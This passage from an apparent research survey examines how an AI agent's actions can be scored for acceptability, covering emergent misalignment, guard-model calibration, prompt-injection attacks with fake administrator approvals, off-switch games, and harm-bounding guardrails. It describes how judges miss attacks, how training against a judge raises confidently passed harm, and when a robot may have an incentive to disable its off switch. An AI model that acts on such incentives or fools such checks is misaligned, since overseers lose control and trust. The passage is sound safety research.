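The better results for clear violations came from asking about the standard or training on labels about it, which supports changing the question from "Is it correct?" to "Is it acceptable?". But the same methods were little better than guessing on subtle violations, even the probe, which was trained on examples of obedience and disobedience. Deleting old backups when asked to free up space is also a subtle case, because it satisfies most of the request and may break a condition that nobody stated.

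When users asked for replies without any punctuation, the models complied only 10% to 24% of the time, but their confidence scores distinguished compliant replies from non-compliant ones relatively well. Heo and colleagues suggest that the models can detect the failure but can't override their tendency to punctuate. A useful estimate of unacceptability therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will avoid the unacceptable reply.

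They left semantic entropy out of the comparison because they consider it unsuitable. If a user asks for a health tip, "Regular exercise strengthens muscles" and "Regular exercise reduces stress" both follow the instructions, but they mean different things, so semantic entropy counts the difference as uncertainty. The argument is sound, and the five harmless clean-ups raised the same problem. But it doesn't prove that semantic entropy would fail on every instruction. The measure could still be useful if a model's samples vary more when it is confused about what the user wants, though an experiment would have to show how useful.

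### Models made broadly misaligned

Sometimes the problem lies in the whole model rather than in one reply. Emergent misalignment occurs when training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. *What do Uncertainty Lens tell about Emergent Misalignment?*, a study from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, examines whether uncertainty can help identify such models.

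The misaligned models were significantly more uncertain than the originals, but uncertainty rose by a similar amount in a control model that the researchers trained on harmless examples. They concluded that the level of uncertainty reflects a change of subject matter in training more than a change in conduct.

The pattern of entropy from token to token did differ. The misaligned models had a higher lag-1 autocorrelation, which measures how far a token's entropy resembles that of the token before it. For entropies H₁ to H_T with mean H̄, the usual formula is

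r₁ = Σₜ₌₁ᵀ⁻¹ (Hₜ − H̄)(Hₜ₊₁ − H̄) / Σₜ₌₁ᵀ (Hₜ − H̄)².

The entropy sequences 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 both have an average of 0.5. The first has an autocorrelation of 0.5 because its high values are grouped together, while the second has an autocorrelation of about −0.83 because its high and low values alternate.

The researchers interpret the pattern as uncertainty about whether to behave well or badly, rather than about wording. This is plausible, because a choice between two synonyms is over after a word, while uncertainty about whether to help or harm a user might affect a whole sentence. But entropy doesn't show which options the model is choosing between. Its autocorrelation will be high in any text that alternates between predictable and unpredictable passages, such as a stock introduction followed by a list of invented names. Bad training could therefore produce the same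 pattern by changing the models' format or making them ramble.

A direct test would interrupt the model at the start of an uncertain passage, sample perhaps fifty continuations, and have judges label each one as aligned or misaligned. If the researchers are right, the labels should divide more evenly there than at other points in the text. One could also separate the two kinds of uncertainty with the identity

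H(text) = H(meaning) + H(text | meaning),

which holds when each text has one meaning. The second term is the entropy of phrasing. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) makes this separation for questions with correct answers, and finds that the extra uncertainty from phrasing is only weakly related to correctness. For the misaligned models, the interpretation requires the first term to rise in uncertain passages, and requires the competing meanings to differ in how acceptable they are.

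The choice of control also matters. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested 12 open models and found emergent misalignment consistently in only two. It appeared after a model had mastered the narrow task, so a fair control should be trained for equally long past that point. Otherwise the autocorrelation could be a sign of overtraining. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) also recommends matched harmless controls and checks that a model hasn't simply lost ability.

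A harmless dataset doesn't guarantee a clean control, either. The blog post *we need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* describes a small Qwen model that appeared emergently misaligned under the usual scoring method after training on ordinary, benign data. Even if the autocorrelation pattern proves reliable, it distinguishes models from each other, while a developer who wants to stop a particular deletion needs a signal that distinguishes that action from the same model's other actions.

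### Agents using tools

The tests on agents come closer to the running example, although they measure success rather than harm. In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) had five models use tools to work through four sets of tasks, including customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. The agents' instructions included the company's policy. A task counted as a success if, for example, the database ended up in the right state.

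Token probabilities did not reliably predict whether a run would fail. The researchers combined them over the steps of a run in many ways, and 91 of the 240 resulting AUROCs were below 0.5. For 21 of these, the whole margin of error was below 0.5, so the more confident runs were more likely to fail. For one model on the telecoms tasks, averaging sequence probabilities over all steps gave an AUROC of 0.73, while using only the first step gave 0.23. On the airline tasks, the average was roughly at or below chance for every model.

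Asking the model whether its run had succeeded worked better overall, but the results were also uneven. This method scored between 0.75 and 0.85 on one set of tasks and between 0.23 and 0.66 on the airline tasks. The individual airline figures are imprecise because there were only 50 of those tasks, but no method was reliable on every set of tasks.

Sampling complete runs and comparing them often worked best, with AUROCs as high as 0.87. The method failed when an agent was consistently bad, like one that deletes the backups ten times out of ten. GPT-4o mini succeeded on only 11% of the telecoms tasks, so most comparisons were between two failed runs, and a judge that looked for matching outcomes gave an AUROC of 0.34.

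Complete runs are also of limited use as a safeguard, because the deletion has already happened by the end of the run unless it takes place in a simulation. Sampling only the next action would give a warning in time. Bouchard and Chauhan did this in one check, to find out whether resampling the replies of the model playing the customer had affected their results. They held an airline conversation fixed and sampled only the agent's next action, and the best AUROC was 0.59. They warn that using such scores as a safety gate without checking them on the model and task in question could let through "confident but incorrect" changes.

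*From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) reports somewhat more encouraging results. A classifier that combined 14 uncertainty measures over a complete run detected failures with an AUROC of up to 0.73. However, false alarms were harmful. When the researchers intervened at a random step in runs that would have succeeded, average scores fell by up to 0.14 for one model and 0.32 for another.

### What carries over from questions to conduct

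Good performance on factual questions is poor evidence that a measure will flag unacceptable conduct. For base Llama 2 models, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 on trivia and 0.24 on the AutoDAN replies. The difference between clear and subtle violations shows that the positive results don't carry over easily from one kind of conduct to another either.

Likelihood and entropy seem mainly to reflect how much an output differs from what the model usually produces. This explains most of the results, though no single experiment establishes it. A harmful reply is unusual for a model that habitually refuses, so the measures flag it. They make a bad telecoms agent's runs look dependable because the agent usually fails. New training raises a model's measured uncertainty whether or not the examples are harmful.

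Methods based on questions about the standard, or on verdicts about it, don't depend on habit in this way, and they detected clear violations. They were weak on subtle ones, which may be partly because Heo and colleagues' experiment used small, old models. None of these studies scored an agent's individual actions against what its principal would have accepted, so the most relevant kind of transfer remains untested.

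## Classifiers that estimate the probability of harm

Companies use guard models to screen what goes into a chatbot and what comes out. Developers train these models on prompts and responses labelled safe or unsafe under a content policy.

Most guard models are themselves language models that reply with a word such as "safe" or "unsafe". Before choosing a word, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score z. To get a probability of harm, a developer keeps only the scores of the two labels and renormalises them:

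p(unsafe) = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_unsafe) + exp(z_safe)) = 1/(1 + e^−d),

where d = z_unsafe − z_safe. If the model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.6, "safe" 0.2 and all other tokens the remaining 0.2, then p(unsafe) is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. The formula returns a probability even for kinds of text that the guard model has never seen, so someone has to check how often its verdicts are right.

### Measuring and correcting confidence

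Suppose a guard model labels 1,000 responses. The scores of the two labels differ by 4 for 600 responses and by 2 for the other 400. The model's confidence is the probability it gives the label it chose.

| Difference in scores | Responses | Verdicts that are correct | Original confidence | Confidence after dividing scores by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 600 | 88% | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 400 | 73% | 0.88 | 0.73 |

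The model is overconfident in both groups, and its ECE is

0.6 × (0.98 − 0.88) + 0.4 × (0.88 − 0.73) = 0.12.

Temperature scaling corrects this by dividing every score by a constant T, the temperature:

p(unsafe) = 1/(1 + e^(−d/T)).

A temperature above 1 moves all probabilities towards 0.5. Here T = 2 reduces the ECE to zero, though real data rarely fit this well. Developers choose the T that best fits a set of labelled examples. Dividing the scores by T doesn't change which label scores higher, so the model's verdicts stay the same and its errors remain.

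A temperature that suits one dataset may be wrong for another. If the model were correct on 97% and 87% of the two groups in a new dataset, its original confidence would be nearly perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.01. Applying T = 2 would raise the ECE to 0.11.

### Guard models in 2024

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine open guard models on twelve public benchmarks. WildGuard had the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) for prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest for responses, at 11.4%. ECE varied a lot between benchmarks. WildGuard's was 4.4% on one set of prompts and 33.8% on another. The models were usually overconfident, and several gave most of their verdicts with a confidence above 90%.

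Temperature scaling did not help much. The researchers chose each model's temperature on one small benchmark and applied it to the rest. WildGuard's average for prompts fell from 14.4% to 14.0%, and the largest improvement for any model was about 3 percentage points. MD-Judge got worse, rising from 11.4% to 14.5%.

Adjusting the temperature can't correct some errors. Liu and colleagues had Meta's Llama Guard 3 classify responses that consisted of a single space, which can't be harmful. It gave "safe" an average probability of 63% when the user's prompt was harmless and 16% when the prompt was harmful. The model was largely classifying the prompt, although its task was to classify the response.

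The most striking result was on jailbreak prompts, where WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9%. F1 combines the share of flagged items that are unsafe with the share of unsafe items that the model flags, and a perfect score is 100%.

Underconfidence must explain part of this result. An F1 of 92.8% implies that at most 13.4% of the verdicts were wrong. Since confidence never exceeds 100%, overconfidence can add no more to the ECE than the share of wrong verdicts. If both figures are right, at least 21 of the 34.9 points must come from verdicts that were correct more often than the model's confidence suggested. A company that sent low-confidence cases to human reviewers would then send them many attacks that the guard model had already identified.

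### Changing what the model estimates

Two guard models from 2026 get their probabilities in other ways. LLaDA-Guard, which Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) describe in *Safety Reconstructed*, compares how well each label explains the text. It is built on a model that fills in hidden words. The researchers hide about 15% of the tokens and measure how well the model restores them, first with the label "unsafe" attached to the text and then with "safe". The score is

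s = log p(text | unsafe) − log p(text | safe),

and the probability of harm is 1/(1 + e^−s). They average the result over three random choices of hidden words.

LLaDA-Guard is designed to take the whole text into account. An ordinary guard model only has to produce one word, so it can rely on an alarming phrase such as "credit card details" and ignore the context. On harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito, WildGuard was right 77% of the time and LLaDA-Guard 88%.

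LLaDA-Guard's average expected calibration error (ECE), which measures the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, was 0.0875, compared with 0.1384 for Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. LLaDA-Guard also made fewer errors at confidence levels above 90%. Its average F1 was 84.9%, almost the same as WildGuard's 84.8%, so the improvement was mostly in calibration.

The conversion from s to a probability assumes that safe and unsafe texts are equally common, as they were in the training data. This is rarely true in use. Suppose LLaDA-Guard gives a message a 0.9 probability of harm, which is odds of 9 to 1. If only one message in 100 is harmful, multiplying these odds by 1/99 gives the corrected odds of 1 to 11, a probability of about 0.08. A guard model can therefore be well calibrated on a balanced benchmark and still greatly overstate the risk in ordinary traffic.

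ProbGuard estimates the probability that a response will turn out to be unsafe when the main model has written only its first few words. Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, define the risk after k tokens as

Cₖ = P(the full response is unsafe | the prompt and the state after k tokens).

To create training targets for ProbGuard, researchers stop the main model after 5 to 15 tokens, let it finish the response 16 times, and have a judge label each result. If the judge calls four of the 16 unsafe, the target is 0.25. ProbGuard learns to predict this number from the prompt and the probabilities of the 50 most likely tokens at each step so far. Once trained, it doesn't need to sample any continuations.

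If all 16 continuations were harmful in the same way, semantic entropy would be zero, but ProbGuard's target would be 1.

Sixteen samples give only a rough estimate. If a response has a 5% chance of turning unsafe, all 16 continuations will be safe 44% of the time, making the target zero. These errors largely cancel out over thousands of training examples, since the targets are right on average.

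Huang and colleagues tested ProbGuard after ten tokens on nine combinations of main model and dataset. Its ECE ranged from 0.007 to 0.099 and was lower than that of all 13 competing methods in eight of the nine combinations. On Qwen3-8B, ProbGuard also reduced the success rate of six kinds of jailbreak, tested with one set of harmful requests, from 54% without a guard to 0.8%.

The researchers used their own judge, CalibEval, to produce the targets for both training and testing, so a low ECE means only that ProbGuard predicts CalibEval's verdicts well. Most of the competing methods were not trained to predict those verdicts, which puts them at a disadvantage.

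CalibEval's judgments matched one dataset's labels on 94% of responses, but GPT-5's matched on only 79%, mainly because GPT-5 flagged 41% of the responses labeled safe. If GPT-5 had been the judge that set the targets, many of ProbGuard's probabilities would have been much higher, and they could have been just as well calibrated.

### Passing on the uncertain cases

A company that sends its guard model's uncertain cases to a person or a stronger model needs a confidence threshold that works on new kinds of input, including the long records that agents produce.

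Guard models built for chat perform poorly on records of agents using tools. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama Guard 3 on such records and on two benchmarks where the model must apply a policy stated in the input. Llama Guard 3's expected calibration error (ECE) was between 32% and 41%. On the agent records its F1 was only 7%, so it missed almost all the harmful cases.

Their remedy was to show a small guard model the same case in several forms. They took 1,000 safety cases and had a language model rewrite them as conversations, records of a single agent, and records of several agents working together. One part of the training compares the model's confidence c on one version of a case with r, the average probability it gives the correct label on other versions. The penalty is

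0.2 × max(0, c − r − 0.05)² + 0.1 × max(0, r − c − 0.05)².

If c is 0.95 and r is 0.70, the penalty is 0.008. If c is 0.70 and r is 0.95, the penalty is half that, because a reviewer can still catch a case where the model is too cautious. The resulting model, UniGuard, had an ECE of between 6% and 10% on the three benchmarks.

Pham and colleagues then chose a confidence threshold on their own data, requiring the model to decide at least 80% of cases by itself. They did the same for a version trained without the calibration penalty. The table gives the results on the new benchmarks, with F1 calculated on the cases each version decided itself.

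| Benchmark | UniGuard's F1 on all cases | UniGuard: cases decided | F1 on those | Without the penalty: cases decided | F1 on those |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent records | 66% | 73% | 75% | 34% | 88% |
| Agent records with a stated policy | 65% | 78% | 67% | 42% | 80% |
| Interactions with a stated policy | 75% | 76% | 82% | 41% | 85% |

The penalty made the threshold far more predictable. A company that had planned to send 20% of cases to reviewers would have had to send about 25% with UniGuard and around 60% with the version without the penalty.

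It is less clear that the penalty helped to identify the errors. The version without it did better on the cases it decided, but it decided far fewer cases. A fair comparison would have both versions decide the same share. On the middle benchmark, declining to decide 22% of cases raised UniGuard's F1 by only about two points, which means many of its mistakes were among the confident verdicts. A suitable threshold also depends on the resources review requires and how serious each kind of error is.

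### A well-calibrated judge that misses harm

Jev is a commercial model that returns only the probability of an answer to a fixed question. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) asked it whether a response contains content that meaningfully helps to cause harm to people, property or society. On 1,609 responses with human labels, Jev's expected calibration error was just 0.014.

They set the confidence threshold at 0.93, the lowest value at which at least 95% of confident verdicts were right on a separate set of 100 responses. Jev's confidence fell below this threshold on 19.4% of the test responses, which would go to a stronger judge. Among the rest, it passed 30 of the 267 harmful responses as safe and flagged no harmless ones.

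Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard had much higher ECEs than Jev, but when they passed on the same share of responses, they confidently missed about as much harm.

| Judge | ECE | Harmful responses confidently passed | Harmless responses confidently flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.014 | 30 | 0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.049 | 29 | 4 |
| WildGuard | 0.056 | 33 | 1 |

There is no contradiction between Jev's low ECE and its 30 misses. Jev gave a confident verdict on about 1,297 responses, so 30 mistakes is an error rate of 2.3%. A perfectly calibrated judge with an average confidence of 97.7% would make that many. Since all the mistakes were missed harm, we can convert this error rate into the share of harmful responses that got through:

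(error rate × share of verdicts that are confident) / share of responses that are harmful = (0.023 × 0.806) / 0.166 = 0.11.

Someone worried about harm wants to know what share of harmful responses the judge misses, but calibration concerns how often verdicts at a given confidence are wrong. The rarer harm is, the more these two rates can differ. If only 60 of the responses had been harmful, the same 30 mistakes would have meant missing half of them.

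A judge can also have a low ECE but be poorly calibrated on one subject. Suppose a judge gives each of 1,000 responses a 2% probability of harm. Of these, 960 are recipes, all harmless, and 40 are medical answers, of which 20 are harmful. Overall, 2% of the responses are harmful, so the judge is perfectly calibrated at this level, even though 50% of the medical answers are harmful.

A stricter threshold reduces the misses but sends more responses to the stronger judge. When Lee and colleagues raised it to 0.99, Jev confidently missed only 1.9% of the harmful responses, but 63% of all responses went to the stronger judge.

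Adding a second guard model helps less than it would if the two models' errors were independent. Llama Guard 3 missed 15 of the same 30 responses, compared with about three expected from independent errors. Stronger models may not solve the problem either. In a separate audit, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught only one of ten responses that Jev had confidently passed but people had labelled harmful. These may be disputed cases more than clear failures, since the two annotators never both called the same response harmful.

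Lee and colleagues also used Jev to train two chat models, rewarding responses to harmful prompts with 1 − p(harm). They used Qwen3Guard's verdicts as the reference for which responses were harmful. Harmful responses that Jev confidently classified as harmless became rarer in all 11 training runs. But in most runs they became a larger share of the remaining harmful responses, because the harm that Jev could detect declined faster.

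The result changed when the reward was 1 for any response that Jev rated below 0.5 and 0 for the rest. Harmful responses that Jev confidently passed rose from 2.4% to 3.9% of responses to harmful prompts in one run, and from 2.0% to 3.7% in another. One likely reason is that this reward is the same at a harm probability of 0.49 as at 0.01, so once a response passes, the model gains nothing by making it safer. The levels are uncertain, because in the audit Qwen3Guard overstated the number of confident misses at least sevenfold. But we clearly can't assume that an ECE measured on a fixed set of responses will hold once a model is training against the judge.

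### Harmful text and harmful actions

All these probabilities of harm refer to labels for text or for records of what an agent did. An agent's next action can be unacceptable even when nothing in its wording is harmful. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, tested Llama Guard 3 on two sets of examples from agents' work. The first was a curated set of tool calls, some of which broke a rule or were destructive. The second came from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in material an agent reads, such as an email. In this set, the violations were the attackers' instructions and the acceptable cases were ordinary user requests.

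| Examples | Violations flagged | Acceptable cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Curated tool calls | 85% | 9% |
| AgentDojo instructions | 54% | 10% |

There were only 35 hidden instructions, so the 54% has a margin of error of about 16 points. The drop is still easy to explain, because Llama Guard 3 received each instruction without its source. An instruction to transfer money is fine if it comes from the user but an attack if it comes from a stranger's email, so some of the attacks may have been impossible to recognise.

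Ray directly tested how much the source of an instruction matters, using 123 pairs of identical tool calls. In each pair, the instruction for one call came from the user, while the same words for the other came from untrusted material that the agent had read. A judge that sees only the call must give both calls the same score, so it can do no better than 50% at picking out the unauthorized one.

Ray gave three general-purpose Qwen models the context as well. The smallest still scored 50%, the middle one 56%, and the largest, with 7 billion parameters, 97%. A judge can therefore take authorization into account if it is capable enough and has the relevant information. However, Ray's pairs were artificial, and the rule was simple: only the user can authorize anything.

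Attackers can also fake information about authorization. In another experiment, Ray added a short, fake note of administrator approval to the AgentDojo attacks. With a fixed threshold, the share of attacks missed rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of the 11 judges. The results for the other three, including two Claude models, were inconclusive.

A guard model estimates P(labelled unsafe under the policy | text), while the agent needs P(principal rejects the action | everything the agent knows). These probabilities can differ even if the guard model is perfectly calibrated. For the command that deletes the backup folder, a guard model might correctly give a probability of harm of 0.01, because labellers would call about one in a hundred such commands harmful, even though the probability that this principal would reject the deletion was 0.24. The guard model's probability can also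 be the higher of the two. For example, a security company may want its agent to write attack code for a test on its own servers, which a content policy would probably forbid.

A guard model that reads a policy along with the case comes closer to what the agent needs, because each company can supply its own rules. It could enforce a rule against deleting backups without approval, but in the running example nobody has written that rule. Pham and colleagues also found that the ability to apply one set of policies doesn't transfer easily to another. Training on policies from one benchmark raised UniGuard's F1 from 65% to 70% on new cases from that benchmark, but hardly changed it on the other benchmark with stated policies.

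## Estimating what the principal wants

In the running example, nobody has written a rule about backups, so the agent must infer from other evidence whether its principal would mind losing them. One approach is to represent the principal's intent as a probability distribution over possible goals. The agent starts with a prior, its probabilities before new evidence, and revises it when the principal says or does something informative. Researchers usually write the goals as reward functions, which give every outcome a number.

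### Learning from what the principal does

Suppose the agent assigns a prior of 0.8 to the goal "any unused files may be deleted" and 0.2 to "keep backups". It then sees the principal restore an old file. It estimates the probability of a restoration as 0.1 under the first goal and 0.4 under the second. To apply Bayes' rule, the agent multiplies each goal's prior by the probability of a restoration under that goal, then rescales the products to add up to 1.

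| Goal | Prior | Likelihood of a restoration | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unused files may go | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.5 |
| Keep backups | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.5 |

If the restoration reveals nothing about whether a second copy of the accounts exists, the chance that deletion is unacceptable rises from 0.24 to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.525. The evidence has made the agent less certain, raising the entropy from 0.80 bits to almost 1. This is the right response because the agent had been leaning towards deletion.

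A second, unrelated restoration would raise the probability of "keep backups" to 0.8 and the chance that deletion is unacceptable to 0.81. Seeing no restoration over the same period would be weaker evidence in the other direction. Its likelihood would be 0.6 under "keep backups" and 0.9 under the alternative, so the chance that deletion is unacceptable would fall from 0.24 to 0.19.

All of these results depend on the likelihoods, which are a model of how the principal behaves. If the principal was only testing the restore function, and would have done so with either goal, the likelihoods should be equal and the chance should have stayed at 0.24. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) gives a mathematical analysis of such errors, which suggests that inverse reinforcement learning (inferring rewards from behaviour) is highly sensitive to many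 plausible mistakes in the model of the person.

### An instruction as evidence

A principal's instructions are also behaviour from which a system can estimate what the principal wants. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) argue in *Inverse Reward Design* that a robot should treat even a written reward function as evidence of what its designer wants, rather than as the definition of it. In their example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't think of lava, so her reward has no penalty for it. If the robot later encounters lava and follows the reward literally, it goes straight across.

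Their central assumption is that a designer tends to write a reward that leads to good behaviour, by her true standard, in the environment she has in mind. Let w be the true weights on features such as steps on grass, and w̃ the weights she writes down. Let φ̃ be the average features of the behaviour that w̃ produces in that environment. Then

P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β w·φ̃),

where a larger β means a more careful designer. By Bayes' rule,

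P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w),

where Z(w) adds up the same exponential over all the rewards she could have written.

The designer's environment contains no lava, so the lava entry of φ̃ is zero whatever she writes. The lava weight therefore drops out of both the exponential and Z(w), and its posterior equals its prior. The robot learns what she thinks of grass but not what she thinks of lava. Similarly, "free up some disk space" is almost no evidence about backups if the principal was picturing a laptop full of old installers, because someone who wanted backups kept would have given the same instruction.

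The agent needs to know what the principal was picturing, though, and often it won't. It also needs to know what else the principal might have said. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) assumes that the set of rewards the designer chose from is known. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the inference to several stated rewards, each written for a different environment, and treats them as independent evidence about one true reward. If the principal had once told an agent to clean up a server but leave the backups alone, that instruction would help the agent interpret the vaguer one about the laptop.

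Having a posterior doesn't make the robot careful. If lava is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1, its average value is zero, and a robot that maximises average reward will drive over it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead drew sample weights w₁, w₂, … from the posterior and had the robot choose the route ξ with the best worst case:

maximise over ξ: minᵢ wᵢ·φ(ξ).

In simulated maps where 5% of the squares were lava, this robot entered lava less often than one that took the reward literally. It did so even with only raw sensor readings and no lava detector. Every method did worse when the designer based the reward on a classifier that could recognize only dirt, grass and targets, since the classifier could label lava as a target.

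Planning for the worst case also makes the robot avoid unexpected good outcomes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that it would avoid a giant pot of gold, and they expected that robots would need to ask the designer follow-up questions. An agent that planned this way would refuse to delete anything its principal had not had in mind, which is safe but unhelpful when the principal needs to free up disk space.

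### When it pays to defer

Uncertainty about goals can also give an agent a reason to let people stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot considering an action worth U to a person. The robot doesn't know U, but the person does. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait, giving the person the chance to switch it off.

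Acting is worth E[U] on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, a rational person allows the action only when U is positive, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. Since max(U, 0) is never less than U and never less than 0,

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

Waiting is therefore never worse than the other two options, and it is strictly better if U could be either positive or negative. This is the familiar result that free information can't hurt a rational decision-maker. Here the information comes from the person's choice.

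Suppose an acceptable deletion is worth 1 to the principal and an unacceptable one is worth −1. The last column of the table is for a principal who makes mistakes. In the paper's model of error, a person allows an action of value U with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)). With β = 1, the principal allows 73% of acceptable deletions and 27% of unacceptable ones.

| Chance that deletion is unacceptable | Delete at once | Do nothing | Wait for a rational principal | Wait for an error-prone principal |
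|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 0.52 | 0 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| 0.525 | −0.05 | 0 | 0.475 | 0.21 |

With the error-prone principal, the agent does best to delete the folder without asking when the chance is 0.24, and to wait when it is 0.525. The same calculation for other values shows that waiting is best only between about 0.27 and 0.73. Below that range the agent expects the principal's wrong refusals to do more harm than the right ones prevent, and above it the agent should leave the folder alone without asking. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible.

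An agent can be too uncertain about what its principal wants. When Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the robot more uncertainty than its evidence justified, it deferred more readily but was less useful, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from.

The result depends on several assumptions. One is that the person is the robot's only source of information about U. The paper acknowledges that a robot with another source might disable the switch, learn what it can, and then decide. Another is that the person knows everything relevant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops this assumption and proves that a robot may then have an incentive to disable the switch even if the person is perfectly rational. For example, an agent that has found a second copy of the accounts might expect a principal who hasn't seen it to refuse for no good reason. Still, some uncertainty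 seems necessary in these models. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that a robot dealing with an imperfectly rational person will keep its off switch only if the robot is uncertain.

### Bounding the probability of harm

The figure of 0.525 is an average over two goals. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) look for a more cautious number. They consider a set of theories about the world, one of which is correct. If only a minority of the theories predict harm, averaging their predictions could hide a real danger. The highest prediction of harm in the set can't be lower than the correct theory's. But relying on it would let a single bad theory rule out every action, so the set has to exclude theories that no longer fit the evidence.

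To do this, the method ranks theories by posterior probability. It keeps a theory if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every point in time,

P(harm | true theory) ≤ max over kept theories of P(harm | theory).

To apply this to the backup folder, we treat the two goals as theories and an unacceptable deletion as harm. The probability of harm is 0.05 under "any unused files may go" and 1 under "keep backups", so the bound is 1 as long as the method keeps both theories. To have 95% assurance even if "keep backups", with its prior of 0.2, is true, we need α below 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01. The deletion then stays blocked until the posterior probability of "keep backups" falls to about 1%, when the average risk is only about 0.06.

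A simpler version applies when observations are independent of each other. It uses the theory with the highest product of posterior and harm probability, and after enough data, that theory's estimate of the harm probability is at least as high as the true probability. But the proof doesn't establish how much data is enough, and an agent's observations are rarely independent because its actions affect what it sees next.

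Bengio and colleagues tested both versions on a game in which an agent chooses among ten options for up to 25 turns. Ten unknown yes-or-no values determine the payoffs, so there are 1,024 possible theories. A payoff above a set level causes an explosion and ends the game. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected nearly every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, explosions were frequent. At values in between, it performed roughly like a guardrail that uses the plain average, sometimes with less reward and more explosions. The bound gives a guarantee that the average lacks, but this experiment gives little reason to expect it to work better in practice.

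A guardrail given the true theory also failed often when it allowed actions with up to a 10% risk of an explosion. Twenty-five actions that each carry a 10% risk have a 93% chance of causing at least one explosion. An agent that makes hundreds of small deletions would need a much lower threshold per deletion than its principal might guess.

Bengio and colleagues point out that as long as records are accurate, the theory that harm has occurred and the theory that someone has recorded harm make identical predictions, so no amount of data favours the one we care about. Estimating acceptability raises a similar problem with "the principal approves" and "the log shows an approval". A low α keeps both theories under consideration, so the guardrail can reject an action that would tamper with the record. The guarantee assumes exact posteriors, which nobody can compute for realistic theories. Bengio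 and colleagues list this as an open problem, along with the risk that an agent finds loopholes in a learned approximation.

Later papers keep the guardrail and try to fill in the gaps. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that estimates the probability that another system's action will have "harmful or otherwise unacceptable consequences". Such estimates become undefined when the scenario has a probability of practically zero, so the guardrail may also reject questions about those scenarios. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), people describe harm in ordinary language, and the posterior covers several interpretations of their words. The guardrail compares the log-odds of harm, ln(p/(1 − p)), with what they would be if the system abstained, and withholds any prediction that raises them too much. Harm that would happen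 anyway therefore doesn't count against the prediction. If the risk is 1% when the system abstains and 24% when it gives the prediction, the log-odds rise by about 3.4.

### Uncertainty in reward models

Developers of language models don't usually keep an explicit list of goals. They train a reward model on people's comparisons of two responses, and the standard formula for the probability that people prefer y to y′ is

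P(y preferred to y′) = 1/(1 + e^−(r(y) − r(y′))),

where r is the score. To find out how far the scores can be trusted, the most common method is to train several reward models and measure their disagreement. In 2018 Leike and colleagues called ensembles a very strong baseline, but they thought that the methods of the time were too poor for reliable use on unfamiliar inputs.

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested whether disagreement among an ensemble's members tracks error. They built ensembles by copying one small pre-trained language model, giving each copy a new final layer, and training all the copies on human comparisons of summaries. A separate model, trained on all the human data, supplied the labels so that the right probabilities were known exactly. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three members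 and 0.36 with 42, the best result, which explains about 13% of the variance. Using the ensemble to select which comparisons people should label next did no better than picking at random. But the averaged predictions were well calibrated. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too alike because they all came from one pre-trained model.

These results came from small models on a single task, but newer comparisons are also mixed. *RewardUQ* (2026) tested two kinds of ensemble, a method that randomly switches off parts of one model, and a Bayesian method, using Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. No method was best in every comparison. The model's size and starting point affected the results most, and some methods did much better when they started with a model that developers had already tuned to predict preferences. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026)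 reports that ensembles and similar methods generally help identify reliable scores, but not consistently across datasets. Its own method did better, and in one comparison cut the average error on the most confident half of the samples from 0.052 to 0.016.

Disagreement between models is easy to measure wrongly, because comparisons determine only the differences between scores. If one model scores two responses 1 and 3 and another scores them 11 and 13, both put the chance that people prefer the second response at 88%, yet their scores for each response differ by 10 points. *RewardUQ* pulls the scores towards zero during training so that gaps like this aren't mistaken for uncertainty.

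The Bayesian method has one reward model with a distribution over the weights of its last layer. For a response with features z, the uncertainty is

u = √(zᵀH⁻¹z), where H = λI + Σ d dᵀ,

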